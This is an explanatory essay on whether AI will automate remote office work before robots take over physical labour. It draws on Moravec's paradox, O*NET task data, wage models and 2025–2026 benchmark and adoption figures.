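# Automating White-Collar Work Before Physical Labour: Timelines and Robot Manufacturing Capacity

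## What is being forecast and why office work is expected to go first

Remote work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection, such as bookkeeping, programming or drafting contracts. Physical labour requires a person or robot on site to move, operate or repair things. Many forecasters expect artificial intelligence to take over most remote work before robots take over most physical labour, because software can be copied, while each robot has to be built. Their estimates of the gap range from a few years to several decades. During that gap, production would still depend on human physical labour, and employers would still need to pay people for it.

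If an AI system could do every remote job tomorrow as well as a competent employee and for less money, companies could run their payroll, software and legal research without staff. They would still need people to fix roofs, lift patients, stock shelves and rewire houses. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used a language model to label the job tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and classed about 34% of them as remote. By this rough measure, about two-thirds of tasks would still need somebody physically present. Many of the displaced office workers would presumably look for that work, though it is much harder to say how long it would stay open to them.

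One common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do essentially all remote work at a competitive cost. The lag is the time from the arrival of such an AI until robots actually do nearly all physical labour.

### Four steps that can overlap

Four things have to happen before the lag ends.

- **Control.** AI has to be able to run a body, turning camera images and touch into movement without a person steering.
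- **Hardware.** The bodies have to be good enough to be worth controlling, with hands, joints and batteries that survive years of shifts.
- **Production.** Factories have to build enough of them.
- **Adoption.** Employers, households and regulators have to put them to work.

Adding up the estimates for each step overstates the lag, because work on one step can begin before another is finished. In the example below, AI masters remote work in January 2030. The durations are invented to show the arithmetic.

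| Step | Duration | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 years | January 2030 | January 2032 |
| Hardware | 3 years | January 2030 | January 2033 |
| Production | 7 years | January 2031 | January 2038 |
| Adoption | 5 years | January 2034 | January 2039 |

If the four steps ran one after another, they would take 17 years and finish in 2047. They overlap in this example, so the lag is nine years. Manufacturers start converting car plants before the final design exists, and employers start rearranging workplaces while most of the robots are still on order. Shortening one step may change little. If control took one year instead of two, the lag would still end in January 2039, because production and adoption determine when it ends.

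Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes such an overlap. Davidson and Hadshar expect a transition period in which existing factories switch to making robots, so production can expand without waiting for new plants. They expect people to keep working during this period, in a stage they call AI-directed human labour. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch the job and advise them as they worked. The AI would also replan the factory around them.

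Davidson and Hadshar's rough guess is that this could raise physical output about tenfold: roughly 2x from bringing workers closer to the best, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from office workers moving into manual jobs. The 3x looks the least reliable because it depends on the gap between average and top firms, and some of that gap presumably comes from equipment that advice cannot supply.

### Moravec's paradox

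The best-known argument for expecting office work to be automated before physical labour is Moravec's paradox, the observation that adult reasoning is easier for computers than infant movement. It predates all current systems. In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec (1988), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that machines could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

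The expectation that office work will be automated first draws on experience from the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their reasoning programs. Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that the pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had chess computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players, but a person had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the physical pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

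Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not especially good at it. They admire skill at chess because it is rare and take walking for granted because everybody can do it. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

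Moravec's claim was about which abilities machines would gain first, and he expected robots to gain the rest eventually. Moravec (1998) recalled that *Mind Children* had predicted humanlike performance on ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years, or around 2028. In 1991 he gave a later date for work as a whole, expecting robots to be able to replace people in every essential task only after 2050.

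The evolutionary explanation needs revising because the human genome holds far too little information to specify the brain's connections, about 400 megabytes compared with something like 100 terabytes (Erdil 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*). Erdil argues that evolution shaped the brain's architecture and way of learning, and that each person then learns skills within a lifetime. A skill is hard for AI to match if it is old and if being better at it strongly improved survival, because natural selection then had both the time and the pressure to refine the underlying design. Abundant training data can make up for worse algorithms, which helps explain why fluent chatbots came before capable household robots.

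Erdil expects AI to take on software engineering, the abstract parts of research, digital art and much of remote management relatively early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. In his view, the need for dexterity makes a job hard to automate, rather than the need to work in person. Teachers and pharmacists, for example, mostly work in person, but their jobs require little dexterity.

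Others doubt that the paradox predicts anything. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has ever tested it. A fair test would compare how difficult a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks will show a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, even if there is none across tasks in general. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012, and that robotics could see a similar breakthrough.

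The point about selection seems right, so the paradox alone cannot support a forecast. Narayanan's further claim, that open-ended reasoning is not easy for AI either, is harder to assess. By August 2026 AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. But proofs can be checked, and Narayanan suggests that AI reasoning may be limited in fields such as law that lack quick and accurate feedback.

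### Data, friction and copying

Forethought gives three practical reasons to expect office work to be automated first, none of which depends on Moravec's account of the brain. First, cognitive tasks are less wide-ranging than physical ones, especially in important areas such as AI research. Second, office work leaves behind documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings that can be used as data, whereas somebody has to pay to collect data on physical tasks. Third, cognitive tasks are entirely virtual, so a program that fails a coding exercise can try again at once, whereas somebody has to clean up after a robot that drops a glass. Thousands of copies of the program can also practise in parallel.

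These reasons concern when AI acquires a skill, and they could weaken. Companies can pay for more recordings of people steering robots, and better simulators would let robots practise without breaking anything.

Once AI has a skill, how quickly that skill spreads depends on how quickly the system can be copied. Developers who have trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies straight away, but Davidson and Hadshar estimate that even a perfect humanoid robot, with roughly human shape and reach, would take years to reach production in the millions. The underlying technologies also seem to improve at different speeds. Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time at about two years for computing power per dollar and a year or less for the efficiency of AI algorithms, and they guess one to four years for robot technology. Because the robot range includes the figure for chips, the argument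 from copying is much stronger than the argument from rates of progress.

### If remote work includes robot control

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks the control step is barely a separate problem. Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job must already have mastered spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and continual learning, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require them. On this argument, the AI could do physical work if it were given a body.

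Binder does not regard hardware as the obstacle either. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Simple machinery can evidently do skilled work if it is well controlled. The remaining constraint is mostly the time needed to build the robots. In Binder's model, robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

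This is partly true by definition. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, is done through a computer, so an AI that could do literally all remote work could do that too. But Binder also observes that remote control has been worthwhile only where a person could not be physically present, so an AI that matched a human teleoperator would still fall short of a worker on the spot. It is also unclear how much designing a gearbox teaches a system about the quick adjustments of force needed to fit one, a question on which robot trials provide better evidence.

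Binder is also unworried about slow adoption. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of delay matter little next to that uncertainty. This is fair for estimating the calendar date of full automation. It doesn't help much with estimating the lag, which starts only when AGI arrives, because a few years could be a large part of it. AI as Normal Technology cites precedents for slower adoption: electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

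Even if Binder is right about control and hardware, office work would still be automated first because robots take time to make, though the lag before physical work followed would be shorter. He thinks the construction boom could plausibly draw more people into factories while it lasted.

### Grades of economic irrelevance

Full human economic irrelevance means that production no longer needs human labour and that labour earns little or nothing. Writers often mean something weaker, so it helps to distinguish three grades.

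In a falling-wages scenario, people still work and can live on their pay, but they earn less. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a textbook production function to show how this could happen. The function is Y = A·L^a·K^b, where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital such as machines and buildings. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. If AI amounts to a huge increase in L while everything else stays fixed, the wage falls. With a = 0.6, for example, ten times as much labour cuts the wage by about 60%. But Barnett stresses that AI would also help to build capital and improve technology, so wages could rise for years.

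**Wages below the cost of living.** When all workers are human, pay cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce shrinks and pay recovers. If AI can replace every worker, wages could fall to the cost of running the AI, which may be far lower. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. His definition of AGI covers physical tasks as well as remote ones, so his scenario already includes robots. His forecast is only about pay. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that living standards will rise sharply even as wages collapse, because people also receive income from investments and other sources.

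At the grade called **production without people**, the economy could carry on if every human worker stayed at home. Moravec described it in 1991, with machines running the companies and doing the research as well as the productive work. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes an economy that could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". Some forecasts use the researcher Ajeya Cotra's term "self-sufficient AI" for much the same condition.

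An economy need not pass through these grades in order. If displaced office workers crowded into manual jobs, pay there could become very low while production still depended on those workers. Production could also become possible without people while those who still worked were well paid, at least for a time.

### Why comparative advantage protects jobs better than wages

That second possibility rests on comparative advantage, the principle that producers do best by specialising in whatever they give up least to do. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion post by the economics writer Noah Smith, illustrates this with a doctor. Suppose that a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, and a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it for medicine would produce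 $1,000 less. The human therefore does the medical work, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing it.

Everybody has a comparative advantage in something, however good machines become, so there is always some work that a person could usefully do. The principle alone does not determine what that work pays. In Smith's example, suppose computing power becomes so plentiful that its best alternative use is worth only $50. Competition would push the price of an AI appointment towards $50. The doctor would still have a job, but the price of a human appointment, worth a fifth as much, would fall towards $10. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds more generally that, in the long run, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

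Smith replies that abundance makes society richer, which raises the demand for AI and therefore the value of its other uses. He grants that this protects people only if something limits AI without also limiting them, as computing power does. People also need energy and land, so AI's owners could bid up the price of both. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed once the land and care they required had more profitable uses.

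During the lag, the shortage of robots would protect manual workers. While robots are scarce, their owners will send them to the most valuable jobs and leave other manual work to people, and the hourly rent for a robot will depend on what customers bid. Once robots are plentiful, that rent will fall towards the cost of making and running one. At Binder's illustrative price of $30,000, a robot that ran continuously for three years would cost a little over $1 an hour, before electricity, repairs and computing. A person doing the same work could not charge much more than the robot's full hourly cost.

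## What task inventories say about work that needs a body

Most estimates of how much work needs a body start from the O*NET database. Its August 2026 release has 1,016 occupational titles and 18,838 task statements, most of them a single sentence such as "Connect wires to circuit breakers, transformers, or other components." O*NET also links these tasks to 2,087 broader work activities that different occupations can share. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the data for 912 of the titles come from people who do the job and from occupational experts. O*NET's *Task Statements* classifies a task as core if it scores at least 67% for relevance and at least 3.0 for importance, and as supplemental otherwise.

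O*NET does not directly record which work people could do remotely, so researchers have to judge this themselves. Some infer it from survey answers about a whole occupation, while others classify tasks or activities one at a time, and the two methods can give very different results.

### Jobs that people can do from home

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, wanted to know how much work could continue during pandemic lockdowns. They used workers' answers to two O*NET surveys to rule out any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions. For example, they ruled out an occupation if its workers used email less than once a month on average, or if handling and moving objects was very important to the job. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of US jobs and, assuming equal hours, about 46% of wages.

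The 37% is an upper bound, because the conditions exclude only jobs with clear obstacles to working from home. Under these conditions, 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers count as able to work from home, and reclassifying teachers would lower the total by about six percentage points. The two economists also rated occupations by their own judgement, which sometimes gave a different result. They judged that childcare workers and couriers could not work from home, although the conditions had not excluded them. They also judged that travel agents and telephone operators, which the conditions had excluded, could be done from home.

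Occupations with nearly 9% of all jobs were disqualified by a single condition, the importance of working directly with the public. Some of that work is face to face mainly by custom, and a machine would not need a body to do it.

### Remote tasks inside in-person jobs

Matthew Barnett labelled the tasks for Epoch AI, as an input to a model of how automating remote work would affect output. He used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and checked a small random sample of its labels by hand. Although 34% of tasks were labelled remote, only about 13% of occupations had that label on all five of their most important tasks. The share was 18% when only the top three tasks were counted.

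If remote tasks were scattered at random, only about 0.5% of occupations would have five out of five (0.34 to the fifth power). The actual figure is 13%, almost 30 times higher, so remote tasks clearly cluster in desk jobs. Even so, if occupations have similar numbers of tasks, those occupations can account for at most 13 percentage points of the 34% of tasks that are remote. Most remote tasks would then belong to jobs that also include important in-person work. An AI that did every remote task would change those jobs a great deal, but people would still be needed for the in-person work.

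Barnett suspects his figure for occupations is so far below Dingel and Neiman's because the pandemic temporarily lowered the standard for acceptable remote work. For example, doctors saw patients by video, and the quality of care may have suffered. The evidence is clearer for schools. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* notes that US school districts with remote learning had significantly worse outcomes.

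The methods also differ. Dingel and Neiman passed any occupation without a clear obstacle, whereas Barnett required a positive label for each of five tasks. Their 37% is a share of jobs, so large occupations count for more, while his 13% is a share of occupations. Barnett's stricter test seems the better guide to what AI could take over at normal standards, though it gives little indication of how many people would be affected.

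### Hours of physical work

In the McKinsey Global Institute report *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) broke about 800 US occupations into about 2,000 activities and judged which human capabilities each activity requires. They then compared these capabilities with what existing technology can do, including technology demonstrated only in laboratories. They estimated that software agents could in theory automate 44% of current US work hours and robots another 13%, for a total of 57%.

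Physical work takes up 35% of all hours in this analysis, and robots could cover a little over a third of it (13 of the 35 percentage points). Agents could cover about two-thirds of nonphysical work (44 of 65 points). The analysis defines both "agent" and "robot" broadly, and a robot is any machine that automates physical work, whether or not it uses AI.

The 57% is an estimate of technical potential, and Yee and colleagues say it is not a forecast of job losses. Adoption also depends on wages, installation costs and policy, and they think it may take decades. Their experts disagreed about the technical potential itself. The 57% comes from the more cautious of two scenarios, and the other gives 65%.

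Barnett found that two-thirds of tasks are not remote, while Yee and colleagues at McKinsey class only about a third of hours as physical. The figures differ partly because Yee and colleagues define physical work by movement, such as operating machinery, positioning materials or using strength and dexterity. Their definition excludes talking to a class or a customer, though this usually happens in person.

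Tasks and hours are different units, so subtracting one share from the other gives only a rough estimate, but perhaps a third of US work needs somebody present without needing much strength or dexterity. A screen and a camera might be enough for some of this work, and customers might insist on a person for the rest. Either way, the supply of robots would have little effect on how long these jobs lasted.

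### The labour that industry would need to expand itself

In 2026, Damon Binder broke down the labour an industrial economy would need if it existed only to build more of itself. He started from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and replaced human workers with the equivalent robots and computer chips. Construction, machinery and electrical equipment dominate the resulting economy. It leaves out most services, including the work of waiters, doctors, babysitters and lawyers, because making more robots does not require them.

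Binder then divided the remaining occupations into O*NET work activities, weighted by the number of people who perform each one.

| Kind of work | Share of labour | How AI might take it over |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, or work a machine economy would not need | More than half | Software, or no replacement |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors and AI control |
| Perception, such as reading instruments or judging by eye | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a cheap drone |
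| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | Robot bodies |

Half of the manual work, or about 17% of all labour in this economy, is in factories, where engineers can design the building and the flow of parts to remove variation. Another 32% (about 11% of all labour) is field work, done outdoors on changing sites. The remaining 18% (about 6% of all labour) is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers especially hard because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. He expects AI-controlled robots to manage most of this manual work, but robot trials are needed to test that.

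More than half is a surprisingly high share for an economy of builders and machinists. Much of this work is routine data collection, paperwork and coordination, which take up a lot of time in a factory. But the category also includes tasks that Binder removes altogether, which is a stronger assumption than giving them to software.

The breakdown is most relevant to whether production could continue without people. It is less useful for judging whether a displaced accountant could find a job, because it leaves out care homes, restaurants and most other places the accountant might look.

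### An electrician's 21 tasks

Industrial electricians, who install and repair the wiring in plants, are an example of what these percentages mean for a single job. O*NET's *Electricians* entry, which also covers nine other job titles, lists 21 tasks and scores the importance of each out of 100. The table below sorts them roughly, and several could reasonably go in a different row.

| What the task needs | Tasks, with importance scores |
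|---|---|
| A computer | Sketches and blueprints (91), planning layouts (80), advising managers on hazards (73), cost estimates (68), records and ordering (68) |
| A voice and a view of the site | Directing and training workers (78) |
| Perception and some handling | Testing circuits (78), diagnosing faults (75), inspecting equipment (75) |
| Hands and a body | Placing conduit and pulling wire through it (91), working from ladders and roofs (89), using tools (88), assembling and installing equipment (86), connecting wires (83), attaching ground leads and power cables (74), repairing wiring (73), making parts (72), helping in emergencies (71), fastening boxes to walls (68), digging and lifting (65) |
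| A licensed person | Keeping the electrician's licence current (83) |

Five of the 21 tasks, or 24%, need only a computer. Weighting the tasks by importance lowers the share to 23%. In the same O*NET entry, 96% of respondents reported using their hands continually or almost continually, and 25% reported never sitting down at work, so the five computer tasks probably fill much less than a quarter of the working day.

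How much AI could help electricians before robots arrive depends heavily on the share of their hours spent on office tasks. If that share were 24% and AI did all of those tasks, each electrician could do about 32% more of everything else. If it were 10%, the gain would be about 11%. Most task inventories leave the share uncertain, because a count of tasks gives a monthly cost estimate the same weight as work that fills every morning.

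The middle rows are the hardest to classify. An AI could interpret a voltage reading at least as well as an apprentice, but something has to open the panel and put the probes on the terminals. In a new factory, permanent sensors could take the reading instead. Binder similarly argues that threading wire through conduit stops being a task if designers lay out cable runs for machines to reach, though existing plants would still need somebody to do it. O*NET describes how people do the work today, in buildings designed for people, so it can exaggerate what robots would have to do in new plants.

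O*NET's entry for electricians also combines different jobs. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, electricians held about 821,000 jobs in 2025, 66% of them at electrical contractors and similar firms and only 6% at manufacturers. O*NET's scores may therefore fit an electrician who wires new houses better than one who maintains the motors in a paper mill.

### Poorer countries

Manual work is a larger share of employment in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman applied their US classification to employment data from 85 other countries and found that people could do fewer than 25% of jobs from home in Mexico and Turkey, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. In countries with less than a third of US income per person, the share of jobs people could do from home may be only half the US share.

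Even these figures may be too high, because they are calculated as if an occupation involved the same work everywhere. Dingel and Neiman compare their results with those of Fernando Saltiel, who used surveys of workers in ten developing economies and found shares between 5% and 23%. The US classification gives 14% for Ghana, compared with about 5% in Saltiel's surveys, and 21% for Laos, compared with about 9%. The two methods agree to within a few percentage points for Bolivia, Georgia and Macedonia. Differences in survey years and coverage may explain some of the larger gaps.

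Farming can be done at home but not remotely, so working from home is an imperfect proxy for remote work. Other economists who applied the same classification pointed out that small family farms could keep operating under a stay-at-home order. Counting farmers as home workers substantially raises the share of jobs that can be done from home in some poor countries, but these farmers still have to dig, carry and harvest. The lower figures, which don't count farmers as home workers, are therefore more useful for estimating what AI could do without robots.

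More of the work in poorer countries would remain after AI took over remote jobs. Robots might also arrive later there, since a robot saves its owner less where wages are low. The McKinsey and Binder breakdowns cover only US labour, so there is no equally detailed estimate of how manual work in poorer countries divides between factories, fields and repair.

### Uncertain labels and the last task in twenty

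All of these estimates depend on judgements about what a task requires. When Dingel and Neiman separately rated the same occupations, they agreed on about 85% of them. Barnett's check of GPT-4o's labels was too small to rule out an error of several percentage points.

Judgements about which work machines can do also go out of date. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne placed physical work with tools near the highest risk of computerisation, and planning and design near the lowest. Scores based on what language models can do reverse that order. Jobs change as well. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records new drone-related tasks in 55 occupations.

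A high automatable share can also be misleading if the remaining tasks are essential, though Binder argues that a few such tasks would do little to limit production. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers. He expects that engineers would probably have automated the remaining task by then. The same calculation gives only a threefold expansion if people still had to do the third of tasks he classes as manual and AI did the rest. Both results assume that people can move freely to wherever the remaining work is.

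Individual jobs are less flexible. Suppose machines could do everything an industrial electrician does except reconnect a cable by feel behind a cabinet. A plant with 20 electricians might keep only one, if repairs could wait until that person was free. A remote plant with a single electrician would still need someone within reach, even if cables rarely came loose, unless it could share a contractor with neighbouring plants.

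## What tests and job data show about white-collar automation

By late 2026, AI systems could complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. They still failed most of the freelance projects in a demanding test of paid remote work, and US unemployment was only about 4%. AI had clearly begun to take over remote work, but its apparent progress depends on whether researchers measure single tasks, finished projects or jobs.

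### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

To calculate an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The agent then attempts the same task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times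 faster than people do.

The original paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a re-estimate on a larger set of tasks, put GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. The last usable reading, which METR added in May 2026, is "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

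Estimates of the doubling time vary with the years and success rate analysts choose. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) based one estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* on METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3x |
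| UK AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7x |
| METR in January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so measuring it requires plenty of tasks long enough for the model to fail. The tasks in the original set ran from one second to 16 hours. Once a model passes most of the longest ones, its horizon lies near or beyond the end of the data, and the results on a few tasks can change the estimate substantially. The measure is therefore least informative for the newest models.

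An employer would usually want more than a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at eight hours and 4 to 1 at four hours, so its 80% horizon is four hours. On this hypothetical curve, its 99% horizon is just under ten minutes. If horizons doubled every four months and the curve kept its shape, later models would reach 80% reliability on 16-hour tasks in eight months and 99% in a little over two years. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, but it expects the trend to be similar.

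Even a long time horizon would not mean that AI could do a day's office work, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and mostly have answers that a computer can score. The people whose times serve as the human baseline had little background knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. The agents did substantially worse when METR's researchers judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

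Horizons also differ between kinds of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) covers self-driving and computer use, among other areas. METR found similar exponential trends but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The 16-hour figure is a result for software and related work.

### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

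Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to ordinary paid work. It draws on 240 completed projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and sound editing. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

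When the test came out in 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later pass rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs' leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current system might do better.

Some of the improvement comes from more generous test conditions. Each agent's spending limit has risen from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent now criticises the work so that the first can revise it. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much the models alone improved, but they remain a fair guide to what AI can deliver, because a customer could use the same setup.

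The failures are often obvious to a person. In Scale Labs' analysis of the early results, 45.6% of failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and some were both. More recently, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional.

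AI is not yet good at catching these failures. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge that had matched human reviewers' overall pass rate on earlier models, but it passed about 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6%. To notice the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which requires the computer skills that the agents lack.

Checking adds to the cost of using AI, because a client would have to pay somebody to find the one result in six that was good enough. If Fable 5 used its whole $150 allowance on every project, computing alone would cost about $950 per acceptable result, compared with an average price of $633 for the human work. Actual spending is lower, because the makers chose a limit that most projects would not reach.

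METR's method does not work on these freelance projects because the agents' success rate does not fall as projects take people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A 16-hour time horizon in software therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of freelance work that agents can do.

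The automation rate applies to a selected sample of projects and does not estimate the share of all remote work that AI can do. The sample draws on 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that involve talking to clients or waiting months for a result. Including conversations with clients might lower the rate. Including more routine paperwork might raise it, because many of the sampled projects need visual design or specialised software.

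### Professional tasks judged by experts

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Experts compare a model's answer with one from a professional, and the usual score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's answer to be at least as good.

GPT-4o, released about 15 months before the first results, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, was the best at launch, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.

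The latest results are harder to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that OpenAI left GDPval out of GPT-6 Astra's launch materials in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs an adapted version of the test, placed Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, and a gap of that size means Astra's work would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol's. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may simply have done less work on each one.

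OpenAI has since moved to an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor in November. The gain is evidence of progress but does not show what share of the projects the model did well.

GDPval's prompts make its tasks easier than the corresponding jobs. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's objection that each prompt contains every detail the model needs, whereas employees spend much of their time finding those details. SemiAnalysis also reports that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two models may not mean much to an employer.

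### Why high scores leave jobs unfinished

Test results in accounting and finance depend heavily on the form of the test. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants*, the recruiting company Mercor gave 12 licensed accountants four month-end exercises based on real company records. The accountants averaged 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% across 20 attempts, each taking less than ten minutes, and cost $0.21, compared with $10.35 for a person.

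*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published for SemiAnalysis, presents a much harder test with long assignments in 11 fields. The best model scored 12%. One finance assignment requires the agent to work through about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, and that every model scored zero in law.

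Neither result is a good estimate of what AI could do in a real finance department. Accountants with an average of 5.5 years' experience presumably do better than 37% in their own offices, where they know the records and can ask colleagues. Mercor cautioned that its exercises suited AI and left out work with clients. SemiAnalysis chose difficult assignments in a few valuable fields, so its 12% does not describe ordinary office work. Safety filters lowered some models' overall scores, but they acted mainly in cybersecurity, biology and alignment and do not explain the zeros in law.

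Results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index seem to differ mostly because of how much the worker has to find out before starting. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* similarly attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. Even the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects come with a written brief and all the necessary files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to be accompanied by real usefulness. But they conclude that the tasks are so self-contained that high scores would not imply the automation of whole digital professions.

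Errors also accumulate when tasks depend on each other. An agent that does each of ten consecutive tasks correctly 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, unless somebody catches the mistakes. An employer may therefore keep a person to supervise an agent that does most of the work. That person may be able to supervise several agents, so employment could fall well before AI can do any job from start to finish.

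### Wide use and smaller gains in output

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that almost 53% of the population had adopted it within three years of it becoming widely available.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis noted in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by early 2031, though adoption often speeds up once a technology becomes familiar. These figures may understate the effect on employment, because they give a small shop the same weight as a bank with thousands of office workers. They may also overstate how much work AI does, since a firm can count as a user without automating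 much.

Software is the best place to look for large effects, because AI is unusually good at programming and programmers adopted it early. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

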